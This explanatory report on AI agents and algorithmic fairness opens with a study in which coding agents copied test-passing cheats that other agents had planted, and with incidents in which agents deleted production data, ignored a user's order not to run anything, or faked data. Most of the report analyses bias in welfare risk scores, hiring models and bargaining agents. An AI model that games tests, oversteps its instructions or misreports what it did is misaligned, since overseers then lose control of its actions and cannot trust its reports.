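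Rejecting the cheats did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. A warning from an honest agent in the team's chat worked better if it came before the system had accepted anything. After the warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the file contained an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82 per cent when the same cheat was marked as accepted.

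Vaid suggests that agents may treat the label as permission, or that the file may simply give them a method that passes the test. Many agents mentioned the acceptance in their written reasoning, but Vaid gives more weight to the experiments that changed only the label, since written reasoning can leave out the real causes. An audit note reversing the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent, which supports the permission explanation. Most agents still copied the cheat, which suggests that having a working method also matters a great deal.

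The results also depend heavily on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a cheat had been accepted. About four-fifths of the agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results don't measure how often agents start cheating in ordinary use. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem.

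The study gives companies that run agents in teams a reason not to rely on how well an agent behaves when tested alone. Agents can largely stop obeying a written rule because of something another agent left in a shared file, even when the model and the rule stay the same. Nobody has shown that destructive commands spread this way. But if one agent used a borrowed token as a shortcut and the team's shared notes recorded it as a success, it would be unwise to assume that the other agents would ignore it.

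### How often this happens

Agents sometimes delete things nobody asked them to delete, but the known cases aren't enough to estimate how often. Crane lists several other cases involving Cursor, including a user who lost a dissertation and an agent that kept running commands after the user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". He was collecting evidence against a supplier, so his list is not representative.

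News reports can also include cases that may not have involved an agent. On 14 October 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) repeated a claim from unnamed sources in the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet that a production company had given an AI agent access to the server holding a finished season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*, and that the agent had deleted the whole season. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a technical breakdown but said it knew nothing about any AI. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4 then investigated, blamed human error and a failed backup, and said no AI was involved. The raw footage survived, but the editors had to start again and the premiere moved to 2027.

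By then the story had spread, and Luis Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*, presented it as a repeat of the PocketOS incident, under a subheading that gave TV4's explanation of human error. Prada also wrote that the PocketOS agent deleted the company's code, when it actually deleted data. The Swedish allegation rests on anonymous sources and the denial on the broadcaster's own inquiry, so an outsider can't be sure who is right. A careful count of incidents would leave the case out or mark it as disputed.

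Incident databases repeat some of these errors, so counts of permanent data loss based on them can be too high. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor with AI-generated summaries. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss", although Railway recovered everything. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) calls the loss permanent, although Lemkin got his data back.

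The count will also miss many cases. A firm that loses its customers' data has good reasons to keep quiet, and a deletion that is reversed in ten minutes rarely makes the news. The PocketOS case became famous largely because its founder wrote a furious post, which had more than 6.8 million views within days, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Mason Leib, 2026). Counts by security vendors may be skewed, because a vendor sells protection against the incidents it counts and mostly sees its own customers, who may be unusually worried or unusually exposed. Vendors may also disagree about whether a blocked command or a deleted test file is an incident.

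Even a complete count of accidental deletions by agents would not give the accident rate, which also depends on the number of tasks in which an agent could have deleted something important. With 100 accidents in a year, the rate would be one in 100,000 if agents had carried out ten million such tasks, but one in 100 million if they had carried out ten billion. A company deciding whether to give an agent access to its servers might reasonably choose differently in the two cases.

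Hosting companies are better placed than journalists to measure this. Railway delays deletions by 48 hours, so it could calculate the share of requested deletions that customers cancel. It would first have to separate agents' requests from those of people and ordinary scripts. In April its API made no such distinction and accepted the agent's command as it would any other with a valid token.

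## How a risk score becomes unfair

Between 2019 and 2023, the city of Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model that gave each welfare application a risk score. Until then, caseworkers had picked out applications that looked wrong and sent them to investigators. The city hoped the model would flag fewer people and be right more often. A flag led to an investigation rather than immediate rejection, but investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced, and applicants might wait longer for their money. If an investigator found nothing, the file looked like routine work, so no single file could show that the model flagged one group too readily.

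Secrecy and complexity can't explain what went wrong with Smart Check. The city took unusual care, partly because of the national childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. It consulted outside experts, tested for bias and disclosed its code. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* notes that the city also chose an explainable model over more opaque ones. Smart Check was an Explainable Boosting Machine, which mostly calculates a separate contribution from each input and adds them up. An official could plot how the score changes with, say, the number of addresses an applicant has had.

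### What the model learned from

Smart Check learned from 3,400 earlier investigations of welfare recipients, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). City staff had labeled each case by whether it had been worth investigating, and the model learned to reproduce those labels. The city admitted that the staff's judgments were partly subjective, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a technical analysis based on totals that the city calculated for the reporters.

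Sennay Ghebreab, an academic whom the city consulted, warned that if investigators had wrongly found fault with one ethnic group more often, the model could learn from the labels that this group makes more errors. The labels also covered only people already selected for investigation, so the model had little chance to learn what an ordinary application looks like. More than half of these cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of the wider population.

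The model used 15 inputs, including previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender and nationality and avoided postcodes, which can indicate ethnicity. They also removed age after objections from the Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their representatives. In March 2022, the council advised stopping the project altogether, according to openresearch.amsterdam, a research platform about the city.

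Even if a model leaves out nationality, other inputs can act as proxies for it. A recent migrant to the Netherlands may well have had several addresses in a short time and have little in savings. If people like that had often received the label in the past, the model would add points for extra addresses, and many of those points would go to migrants. The plotted curve for addresses would show the extra points but not who tends to receive them. To find that out, the city would have to compare scores by nationality, which requires the information it kept out of the model.

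Applications with a score above 0.56 went on to further investigation.

### Four ways to count wrong flags

Lighthouse Reports gives results for the first version of the model, separated by whether applicants had Dutch nationality:

| Measure | What it is | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | Share of the group that the model flags | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate (FDR) | Share of the flags that are wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |
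| False positive rate (FPR) | Share of people with nothing wrong whom the model flags | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |

The last three measures all count false positives but divide them by different totals, so their results can differ greatly. In the earlier example of a city that flagged 60 of 1,000 claims, 36 of them wrongly, the FDR is 60 per cent (36 of the 60 flagged claims), but the FPR is only 3.8 per cent (36 of the 950 claims that were in order).

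In Amsterdam, the false discovery rate (FDR) and the false positive rate (FPR) were both calculated correctly but suggest opposite biases. Flagged applicants were more likely to have done nothing wrong if they were Dutch, which suggests that the model was too hard on Dutch people. But among all applicants who had done nothing wrong, the model flagged 44 per cent of those without Dutch nationality and 26 per cent of those with it, which suggests that it was too hard on people who weren't Dutch.

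The city chose to equalise the false positive share to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By this measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30 per cent more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one, and men were 14 per cent more likely than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing a model. The caseworkers instead wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

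### Reweighting and the pilot

To correct the model, Amsterdam changed how much each past case counted in training, a technique called reweighting. In an invented example, the data contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of them labelled investigation-worthy, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them with that label. If each labelled Western case counts as 1.25 cases and each labelled non-Western case as 0.83, both groups have the equivalent of 50 labelled cases. Cases without the label get the opposite adjustment. The weighted data then contain no overall link between nationality and the label, so the model gains less by using proxies for nationality. Amsterdam adjusted its weights in the same directions.

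It seemed to work, as Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, and internal tests showed the model to be 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, describes the model as treating groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants had grown substantially in false discovery rate, the share of flagged applicants who were flagged wrongly. Full-time parents, whom the model already flagged wrongly more often than other people, were now at a greater disadvantage, and the city had not tested for bias related to parenthood.

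The city then used the model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023. The bias was now reversed, with women 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also sent more people to investigation than before and was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted it. In November, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the project, and the city council agreed the following April.

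openresearch.amsterdam gives a different account, in which the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. On performance, Lighthouse's account seems better supported, because it rests on counts from the pilot that the city supplied. On bias, the two accounts may be compatible. Suppose the pilot covered 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men. That is a difference of 22 per cent, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. With three times as many wrong flags, chance would be a much less likely explanation. In any case, the city had made it a condition that the model must not discriminate, and it could not show that the condition was met.

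Nobody has established why the direction changed. The reweighting may have overcorrected, or the people who applied that summer may have differed from those in the old files. It is also unclear why the new pattern resembles the caseworkers' pattern.

### When the base rate changes

The pilot flagged too many applicants because its threshold of 0.56 was suited to the training data, where more than half of the cases carried the label. Errors are much rarer among ordinary applicants.

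When the base rate is lower, a much smaller share of the model's flags are right, even if the model is just as good at distinguishing applications that need investigating from those that don't. Suppose it flags 50 per cent of the applications that need investigating and 30 per cent of those that don't. With 1,000 applications and a base rate of 50 per cent, it flags 250 correctly and 150 wrongly, so 62.5 per cent of its flags are right. With a base rate of 7 per cent, it flags 35 correctly and 279 wrongly, so only about 11 per cent are right.

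The meaning of a score also changes with the base rate. If a score of 0.56 meant a 56 per cent chance of a problem among the old cases, it would mean a chance of about 9 per cent where the base rate is 7 per cent, assuming that applications with and without problems otherwise look the same as before. The city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94 to be 56 per cent sure again. The 7 per cent is the share of applications that caseworkers flagged, which is only a stand-in for the true base rate. The true rate could be higher because caseworkers miss things, or lower because more than half of their investigations found nothing wrong. The Participation Council put outright fraud at about 3 per cent of applications.

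Lighthouse Reports thinks that the pilot's threshold was too low and that raising it would have fixed the excess of flags but not the reversed bias. That seems right. A group's false positive share equals its false positive rate multiplied by the share of its applicants with nothing wrong. In the old cases, fewer non-Dutch applicants had nothing wrong, so equalising the false positive share would have left them with a higher false positive rate. If base rates had then fallen to a similar low level in both groups while each group's false positive rate stayed the same, non-Dutch applicants would again have been wrongly flagged more often. The pilot found the opposite, so something else must have changed too.

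### Why the measures conflict

A short derivation shows how the FDR and the FPR are connected. Let p be a group's base rate and TPR the true positive rate, the share of true cases that the model flags. In a group of N people there are pN true cases, so the model correctly flags TPR × pN people. If a share FDR of all flags is wrong, there are FDR/(1 − FDR) wrong flags for every correct one. The number of wrong flags is therefore TPR × pN × FDR/(1 − FDR). Dividing this by the (1 − p)N people with nothing wrong gives:

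FPR = p/(1 − p) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × TPR

Smart Check's published figures are enough to calculate the base rates. Wrongly flagged applicants made up 13.70 per cent of all Dutch applicants and 25.86 per cent of Dutch applicants with nothing wrong. So about 53 per cent of Dutch applicants had nothing wrong, and the base rate, p, was about 47 per cent. The same calculation gives a p of about 60 per cent for non-Dutch applicants. The TPR was about 44 per cent for Dutch applicants and 59 per cent for non-Dutch applicants.

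Suppose a model has a TPR of 50 per cent and an FDR of 35 per cent for both groups. Of 1,000 Dutch applicants, 470 are true cases. The model flags 235 of them, along with about 127 of the 530 people with nothing wrong, so the FPR is about 24 per cent. Of 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, 600 are true cases. The model flags 300 of them, along with about 162 of the other 400 people, so the FPR is about 40 per cent. The group with more true cases gets more correct flags and therefore, at the same FDR, more wrong ones. Its FPR is higher because these wrong flags fall on fewer people with nothing wrong.

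*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used an equivalent formula to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that high-risk ratings were correct about equally often for both groups. In the data, which came from a county in Florida, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. With base rates that far apart, the score could not have had equal FDRs for both groups without some difference in the other error rates.

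Chouldechova's result is that when base rates differ, two groups with the same FDR cannot also have both the same FPR and the same TPR. There is an exception if the model never flags anybody wrongly, because the FDR and FPR are then zero for everyone. (A model that finds no true cases is no use to anybody.)

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, without a threshold. They set three conditions. The first, calibration, requires that in each group 70 per cent of the people who score 0.7 are true cases, and likewise for every other score. The second is that true cases have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who are not true cases also have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or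 the score predicts perfectly.

Let x be the average score of true cases and y the average score of other people, and suppose that both are the same in the two groups. If the score is calibrated, each group's average score equals its base rate, p, so p = px + (1 − p)y. When the groups have different base rates, this equation can hold for both only if x is 1 and y is 0, which means that the score is never wrong. The same argument applies whether a model or a caseworker estimates the probabilities.

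### Improving one measure need not worsen another

The two theorems show that the gaps between groups cannot all be zero. An imperfect model may still have gaps far larger than the base rates require, and its developers can then reduce several at once. The theorems therefore don't support the common reading that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. Lighthouse Reports gives this reading when it compares the search for fairness to a game of "whack a mole."

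An invented second model shows how. It keeps the base rates of 47 and 60 per cent:

| Measure | First model: Dutch / non-Dutch | Gap in points | Invented model: Dutch / non-Dutch | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 34.6% / 53.0% | 18.5 | 35.6% / 38.0% | 2.4 |
| FDR | 39.6% / 33.3% | 6.3 | 34.0% / 29.0% | 5.0 |
| FPR | 25.9% / 43.9% | 18.0 | 22.8% / 27.6% | 4.7 |
| False positive share | 13.7% / 17.7% | 4.0 | 12.1% / 11.0% | 1.1 |
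| TPR | 44% / 59% | 15 | 50% / 45% | 5 |

Every gap is smaller with the invented model. It would have to be more accurate than the real one, especially for Dutch applicants, and it would find fewer of the true cases among non-Dutch applicants. It is unknown whether the city's data could have supported such a model, but the base rates did not rule it out.

In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) tested whether groups could be kept within 5 percentage points of each other on three measures at once: the false positive rate, the share of true cases missed and the share of flags that are right. They found many combinations within this limit when base rates differed by less than 20 points, particularly when base rates were near 50 per cent. They also found many in employment data from New York, but none in results from a Ukrainian language exam, where the base rates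 were about 4 per cent for girls and 11 per cent for boys.

In their experiments, they already knew the true outcomes when they searched for suitable lists of people. The results show that a fair enough selection exists, but a model that has only the inputs might not find it. Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder came closer to practice in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (2022) by adjusting the outputs of existing models, which improved several conflicting measures together with little loss of performance. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 real datasets in which the measures also conflicted less than the theorems suggest. Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version of their theorem, but it mainly applies when the allowed gaps are very small, so it leaves more room if a city would accept gaps of 5 points.

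*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) makes it possible to estimate how much of Amsterdam's gap was unavoidable. It proves that the gap in flag rates plus the gap in TPR or FPR, whichever is larger, must be at least the gap in base rates multiplied by TPR minus FPR. TPR minus FPR indicates how informative the flags are. For the first Smart Check model, that minimum is about 2.4 percentage points, while the actual total was 36.5. Most of the disparity on these measures therefore came from the particular model rather than from the mathematical limit.

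The metaphor is accurate for a model that has reached the limit, where a developer can narrow one gap only by widening another or weakening the predictions. It also describes what happened in Amsterdam, where the FDR gap grew as the other shrank. But a city official who believes the metaphor always holds has no reason to look for a better model, and a supplier could use the same belief to excuse a bad one.

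### Which measure should count

A developer who gets close to the limit still has to choose between measures, and the case for each depends on whose position one considers. For an applicant who has done nothing wrong, the false positive rate is the chance of an undeserved investigation. Kleinberg and colleagues defend their second and third conditions on similar grounds, arguing that honest people in a group that consistently gets higher scores have done nothing to deserve them.

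The argument for an equal FDR, or for calibration, is that a score should mean the same for everybody. If a flag is right 60 per cent of the time for one group and 67 per cent for another, an investigator has a reason to treat people with the same flag differently, which is what the designers wanted to prevent. Amsterdam rejected the FDR because the city considered it a measure of efficiency, not of harm to vulnerable groups. This seems to undervalue the FDR slightly, since a man whose flag is less likely to be justified than a woman's also has grounds to complain of unequal treatment.

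The city's chosen measure, the false positive share, has a weakness the city may not have intended. It divides by the whole group, including people whose applications really did have problems, whereas the FPR divides only by those whose applications did not. If 10 per cent of each group were wrongly flagged and the base rates were 47 per cent for Dutch applicants and 60 per cent for the rest, the FPR would be about 19 per cent for Dutch applicants and 25 per cent for the rest. An honest non-Dutch applicant would still be more likely to be wrongly flagged, even though the city had met its target.

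Which error rate matters more depends on what a flag leads to. Chouldechova considers a sentencing rule in which high-risk defendants get the longest permitted sentence and others the shortest. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference between two groups' average sentences is then the difference in their FPRs multiplied by the difference between the longest and shortest sentences. So when a flag brings a penalty, unequal FPRs lead to unequal punishment of people who did not reoffend. If a flag instead brings help, such as extra tutoring for a struggling pupil, being missed is worse, and the TPR matters more. Matsui Smola and Smola suggest that courts might put equal error rates first, while employers might care more about selecting the same share of each group.

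Equalising error rates also has drawbacks. Chouldechova calculates that giving Black defendants the same false positive rate as white defendants, while keeping the same share of high-risk ratings correct, would mean missing about 70 per cent of the Black defendants who go on to reoffend. In some cases Chouldechova would prefer to let the share of correct ratings differ between groups, perhaps by using a different threshold for each. Two people with the same score could then be treated differently because of their race, which defenders of calibration object to.

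Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if two groups' data differ at all, a model can satisfy any finite list of fairness criteria and still violate another one. Their definition of unfairness is very broad and includes differences between groups that nobody would mind. But the problem did occur in Amsterdam, where the city corrected for nationality and missed the effect on parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, similarly objected that a reweighted model could treat migrants fairly on average and still be unfair to migrant women.

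### If the labels are wrong

All of these comparisons depend on knowing which flags were wrong. In Amsterdam, investigators decided that, and if they judged one group more harshly, the tests could miss that bias completely.

Suppose two groups of 1,000 applicants each contain 400 people with real errors. Investigators label the first group correctly, but in the second they also label 100 people who did nothing wrong as having errors. A model then learns to reproduce these labels perfectly. Measured against the labels, its false discovery rate and false positive rate are zero in both groups, and it finds every true case. In reality, a fifth of its flags in the second group are wrong, and it flags one in six of that group's applicants without errors. The flag rate, the only one of these measures that can be calculated without labels, is 40 per cent in the first group and 50 per cent in the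 second. But the city would probably conclude from this difference that the second group makes more errors.

Chouldechova acknowledges this problem for COMPAS. The study counts a defendant as a reoffender only if the authorities recorded a new offence, and American police clear only about 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19 per cent of property crimes. If offenders in one group are caught more often, the base rates of 51 and 39 per cent partly reflect policing, and the error rates calculated from them may be misleading.

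Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) argues that nobody can reliably measure a person's risk of committing fraud, so developers use inaccurate and biased substitutes. In Amnesty International's view, better data would not solve this, because the bias comes from the society and institutions that produce the data. It argues that even with flawless data, a model built to look for welfare fraud would concentrate its scrutiny on people who are already marginalised. Amnesty International wants governments to ban risk profiling in social security, policing and migration.

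The criticism is strong for a label like "investigation-worthy", which records an official's opinion, but weaker for checkable facts, such as whether an applicant left out a bank account. Investigating a random sample of applications would also reveal errors among people caseworkers had never suspected, but it would not remove prejudice from the investigators' judgments. To address that prejudice, the city could have two investigators assess the same file without seeing the applicant's name or nationality, and compare their answers.

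A ban on risk scores would also leave open how to choose whom to investigate. When Amsterdam withdrew Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers who, by the city's own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, told the Pulitzer Center reporters that going back to them was itself a decision in favour of a biased process. But the evidence against both the caseworkers and the model depends on investigators having correctly judged which applications were in order.

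## Disadvantages that the affected people cannot see

Amsterdam could look for bias in Smart Check because it had the scores of thousands of applicants, but someone who sells a second-hand bicycle through an AI agent sees only one price. Outside an experiment, sellers can hardly ever find out what a different agent would have got for them. Anthropic recorded this in its Project Deal experiment by comparing what the same person's belongings would sell for with different agents.

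In December 2025 the company recruited 69 employees at its San Francisco office and gave each a budget of $100. Its model Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted to bargain. Each person's agent then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat system without consulting anyone.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had a 50 per cent chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. The employees did not know how the four markets differed. Only one of the four, an all-Opus market, was real. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people handed over the goods they had traded. Haiku's deals were only simulated, so nobody lost money because of them.

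For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each difference is about a fifth of the $12 median price. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. People also completed about two more deals when they had Opus. That estimate is more reliable than the price estimates because models were assigned to people at random. The price estimates cover only items that sold, and Opus may have been better at finding good opportunities.

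Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. Sellers who gave this instruction got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews. An employee who suspected a bad deal would probably have gained little by asking Haiku to be tougher.

### Whether anyone noticed

Afterwards the employees rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning balanced. Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results, 17 put Opus higher and 11 put Haiku higher.

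Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the disadvantage itself. The 17 to 11 split could easily be chance, but even if two-thirds of such people truly preferred what Opus got them, a survey of 28 would reach statistical significance only about 38 per cent of the time. The fairness average may also be misleading, because the two ends of the scale stand for unfairness to one party and to the other. If those parties are the seller and the buyer, a Haiku user who sold too cheaply and one who paid too much would pull the average in opposite directions.

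However, the employees could see the results of all four markets when they answered, which is far more than a normal customer sees. A man who got $38 for a broken bike couldn't tell how much he had lost even if he heard that a friend got $65, because the friend sold a different bike to a different buyer. Measuring the loss requires running the same sale twice with different agents, and the company that supplies the agents is in the best position to do that.

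The participants were a small group of volunteers who worked for the maker of the models and were trading with colleagues. At least one asked his agent not to haggle because he wanted to seem nice. The experiment compared only two models. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), which tested models on a set of bargaining tasks, did not consistently find a strong link between a model's size and its results. The bigger model may therefore not always win, and the gap may not always be about a fifth. It could be larger between strangers with more money at stake.

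### The same application with a different name

A rejected job applicant usually knows less than the man with the bike, who at least has a price. Researchers test whether a language model treats applicants differently by giving it the same application twice with one detail changed.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applicants each. In each pair, one applicant had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one, and the model decided whether to invite each of them to a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, chose White names 2.12 percentage points more often, slightly more than the 1.6-point gap that an earlier field experiment had found at 108 large American companies. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear difference. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo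 favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models with results favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

Results from one old model are weak evidence of a general reversal. But an employer that tested GPT-3.5 and then switched to a newer model could have replaced one bias with the opposite bias without changing anything else.

GPT-3.5-turbo gave both applicants the same answer in 94 per cent of pairs. In the other 1,396 pairs, it favoured the applicant with the White name 953 times and the applicant with the Black name 443 times. A rejected applicant with a Black name would therefore most likely have been rejected with a White name too, and sometimes the Black name helped. Yet if 50,000 Black applicants were screened this way, a gap of 2.12 percentage points would mean about 1,060 fewer interviews.

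### Bias that appears in realistic settings

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first used plain prompts that told the model not to discriminate, and the gaps between groups were close to zero. They then added details a real employer would include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, the gap in one model, Mistral Small, rose from 2 to 11 per cent in favour of Black candidates. Across all their tests, interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent, and whenever a gap appeared it favoured Black and female candidates.

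The gaps were hard to predict. In three commercial models, the gap disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning before deciding, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity from Meta's careers page was responsible, but removing it left the gap about the same. The models' written reasons did not mention race or gender, even for résumés where changing the name had changed the decision. An employer that had tested only the plain prompts would have approved all of these systems.

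Newer models may do better. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) sent five current models 40,726 requests about job applications, loans and emergency patients. None of its 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction for the number of comparisons. In hiring, Black names scored about 0.05 points higher on a five-point scale, a difference too small to count. When the models ranked four candidates, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, at least as much as any demographic difference in the rankings. This is a less familiar kind of unfairness, and an applicant whose surname puts her at the bottom of an alphabetical list would not know that the order mattered.

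The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Vohra and Ravikiran used short, plain prompts, and Karvonen and Marks also found almost no bias with prompts like these. The five models may be fair in general, or fair only when the prompt is simple. Testing them with a real company's careers page and a strict quota would better reflect how employers are likely to use them.

### Pay and writing style

A model that treats two people equally when choosing whom to interview may still estimate a lower salary for one of them. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés, with identical work history, education and skills, and asked five models to estimate a salary for each version. Each model answered once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was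 higher for the male versions, by 0.98 to 2.82 per cent. The models included GPT-3.5 and other older ones, so current models might give different figures.

The versions also differed in wording. They might call a man "decisive" and a woman "empathetic", as people often do. To separate the effects of wording and identity, Keita and colleagues tested four of the models on 300 résumés that varied the two independently. Male-sounding wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, but a male name, title and pronouns did so in only four. Much of the pay gap therefore came from wording. An applicant can easily replace "empathetic" with "decisive", but only if she knows that the word lowers her estimate.

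Applicants also can't know which model will read their résumé. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) starts from 2,245 résumés written by people and reports that models favour versions they wrote over equivalent ones by people or other models. Two equally good candidates could get different results because one of them used the same model as the employer.

Even when a recruiter makes the decision, a model may have summarised the application first. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) compares nearly a million summaries of 1,073 invented résumés under different names. The differences linked to names were mainly in the evaluative wording and less in the facts. A recruiter who reads that a candidate is "capable" cannot tell that the model would have described the same career as "impressive" under another name.

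### Everyday choices

Personal agents now book appointments and buy things for their users, making many small choices along the way. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, looked for bias in such choices. They had GPT-5.4 write short scenarios, each with two reasonable options, based on ordinary activities from an American time-use survey. The model then played 20 invented people from each of several groups, defined by race, gender identity or political views, and chose for them. The researchers collected 506 scenarios in which the groups' choices differed significantly.

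In 20 scenarios that offered a choice between a formal and an informal channel, Native American and Pacific Islander characters took the formal one 39.9 per cent of the time, compared with 57.4 per cent for White, Black and Asian characters. One such choice hardly matters, but an agent that texts a plumber instead of requesting a written estimate leaves its user with less evidence if the job goes wrong. The user may never learn that the agent would have acted differently for somebody else.

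When the researchers repeated 306 of the scenarios on two other models, the groups ranked in largely the same order in 92.8 per cent of them on one model and 94.1 per cent on the other. The number 506 doesn't show how common such bias is, because Alexander and colleagues were searching for it and rewrote scenarios up to three times if they showed no difference. They also told the model which group each character belonged to, whereas a real assistant would often have to guess. However, Cha (2026) points out in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* that a single test without any history can miss how an assistant treats a particular person, because assistants increasingly adapt to each user's history.

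Alexander and colleagues then showed pairs of cases to 500 people and asked which case more deserved a review. Their 8,010 choices produced a collective ranking, but individuals agreed on the same pair only 52.9 per cent of the time, barely more than chance. This seems to be partly because people accept stereotypes they find believable. In one scenario, the female characters were more likely to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this made women look fearful, while another thought it was just what a woman would do. Making a comparison visible helps, but people may still see nothing wrong with it.

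### When many employers use one model

Suppose ten employers screen applicants independently, and each wrongly rejects a suitable applicant 30 per cent of the time. The chance that all ten reject the same suitable applicant is 0.3 to the tenth power, or about 6 in a million. If all ten use the same model and get the same result from it, the chance is 30 per cent. An applicant rejected by all ten sees the same ten rejections in either case, and will naturally take them for ten separate opinions.

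Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, recall the case of Kyle Behm, from a book by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. Behm applied for one job after another without success, and eventually learned that all the firms were using the same hiring algorithm. It had apparently picked up on his mental health condition and marked him down for it. (The lawsuit against Workday, whose screening software many large companies share, comes up in a later section.)

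Real employers use different models, but these learned from similar data and share some weaknesses. Even a small overlap greatly increases the share of suitable applicants whom every employer rejects. Suppose each of the ten models still wrongly rejects 30 per cent of suitable applicants, but one suitable applicant in ten has a trait that leads all ten models to reject them, such as a long gap between jobs. Then about 10 per cent of suitable applicants are rejected everywhere, compared with 6 in a million when the models' errors are independent. No employer would notice, because its own error rate is still 30 per cent.

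*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. On one large set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. The errors of more accurate models overlapped more, even if different companies had built them. The researchers then simulated 20 firms that rank applicants for the same kind of job and interview the top quarter. If the firms' rankings were random and unrelated, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. If every firm used the same ranking, 75 per cent would get none. With a random mix of real models, the figure was around 20 per cent. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all of them were rejected in error.

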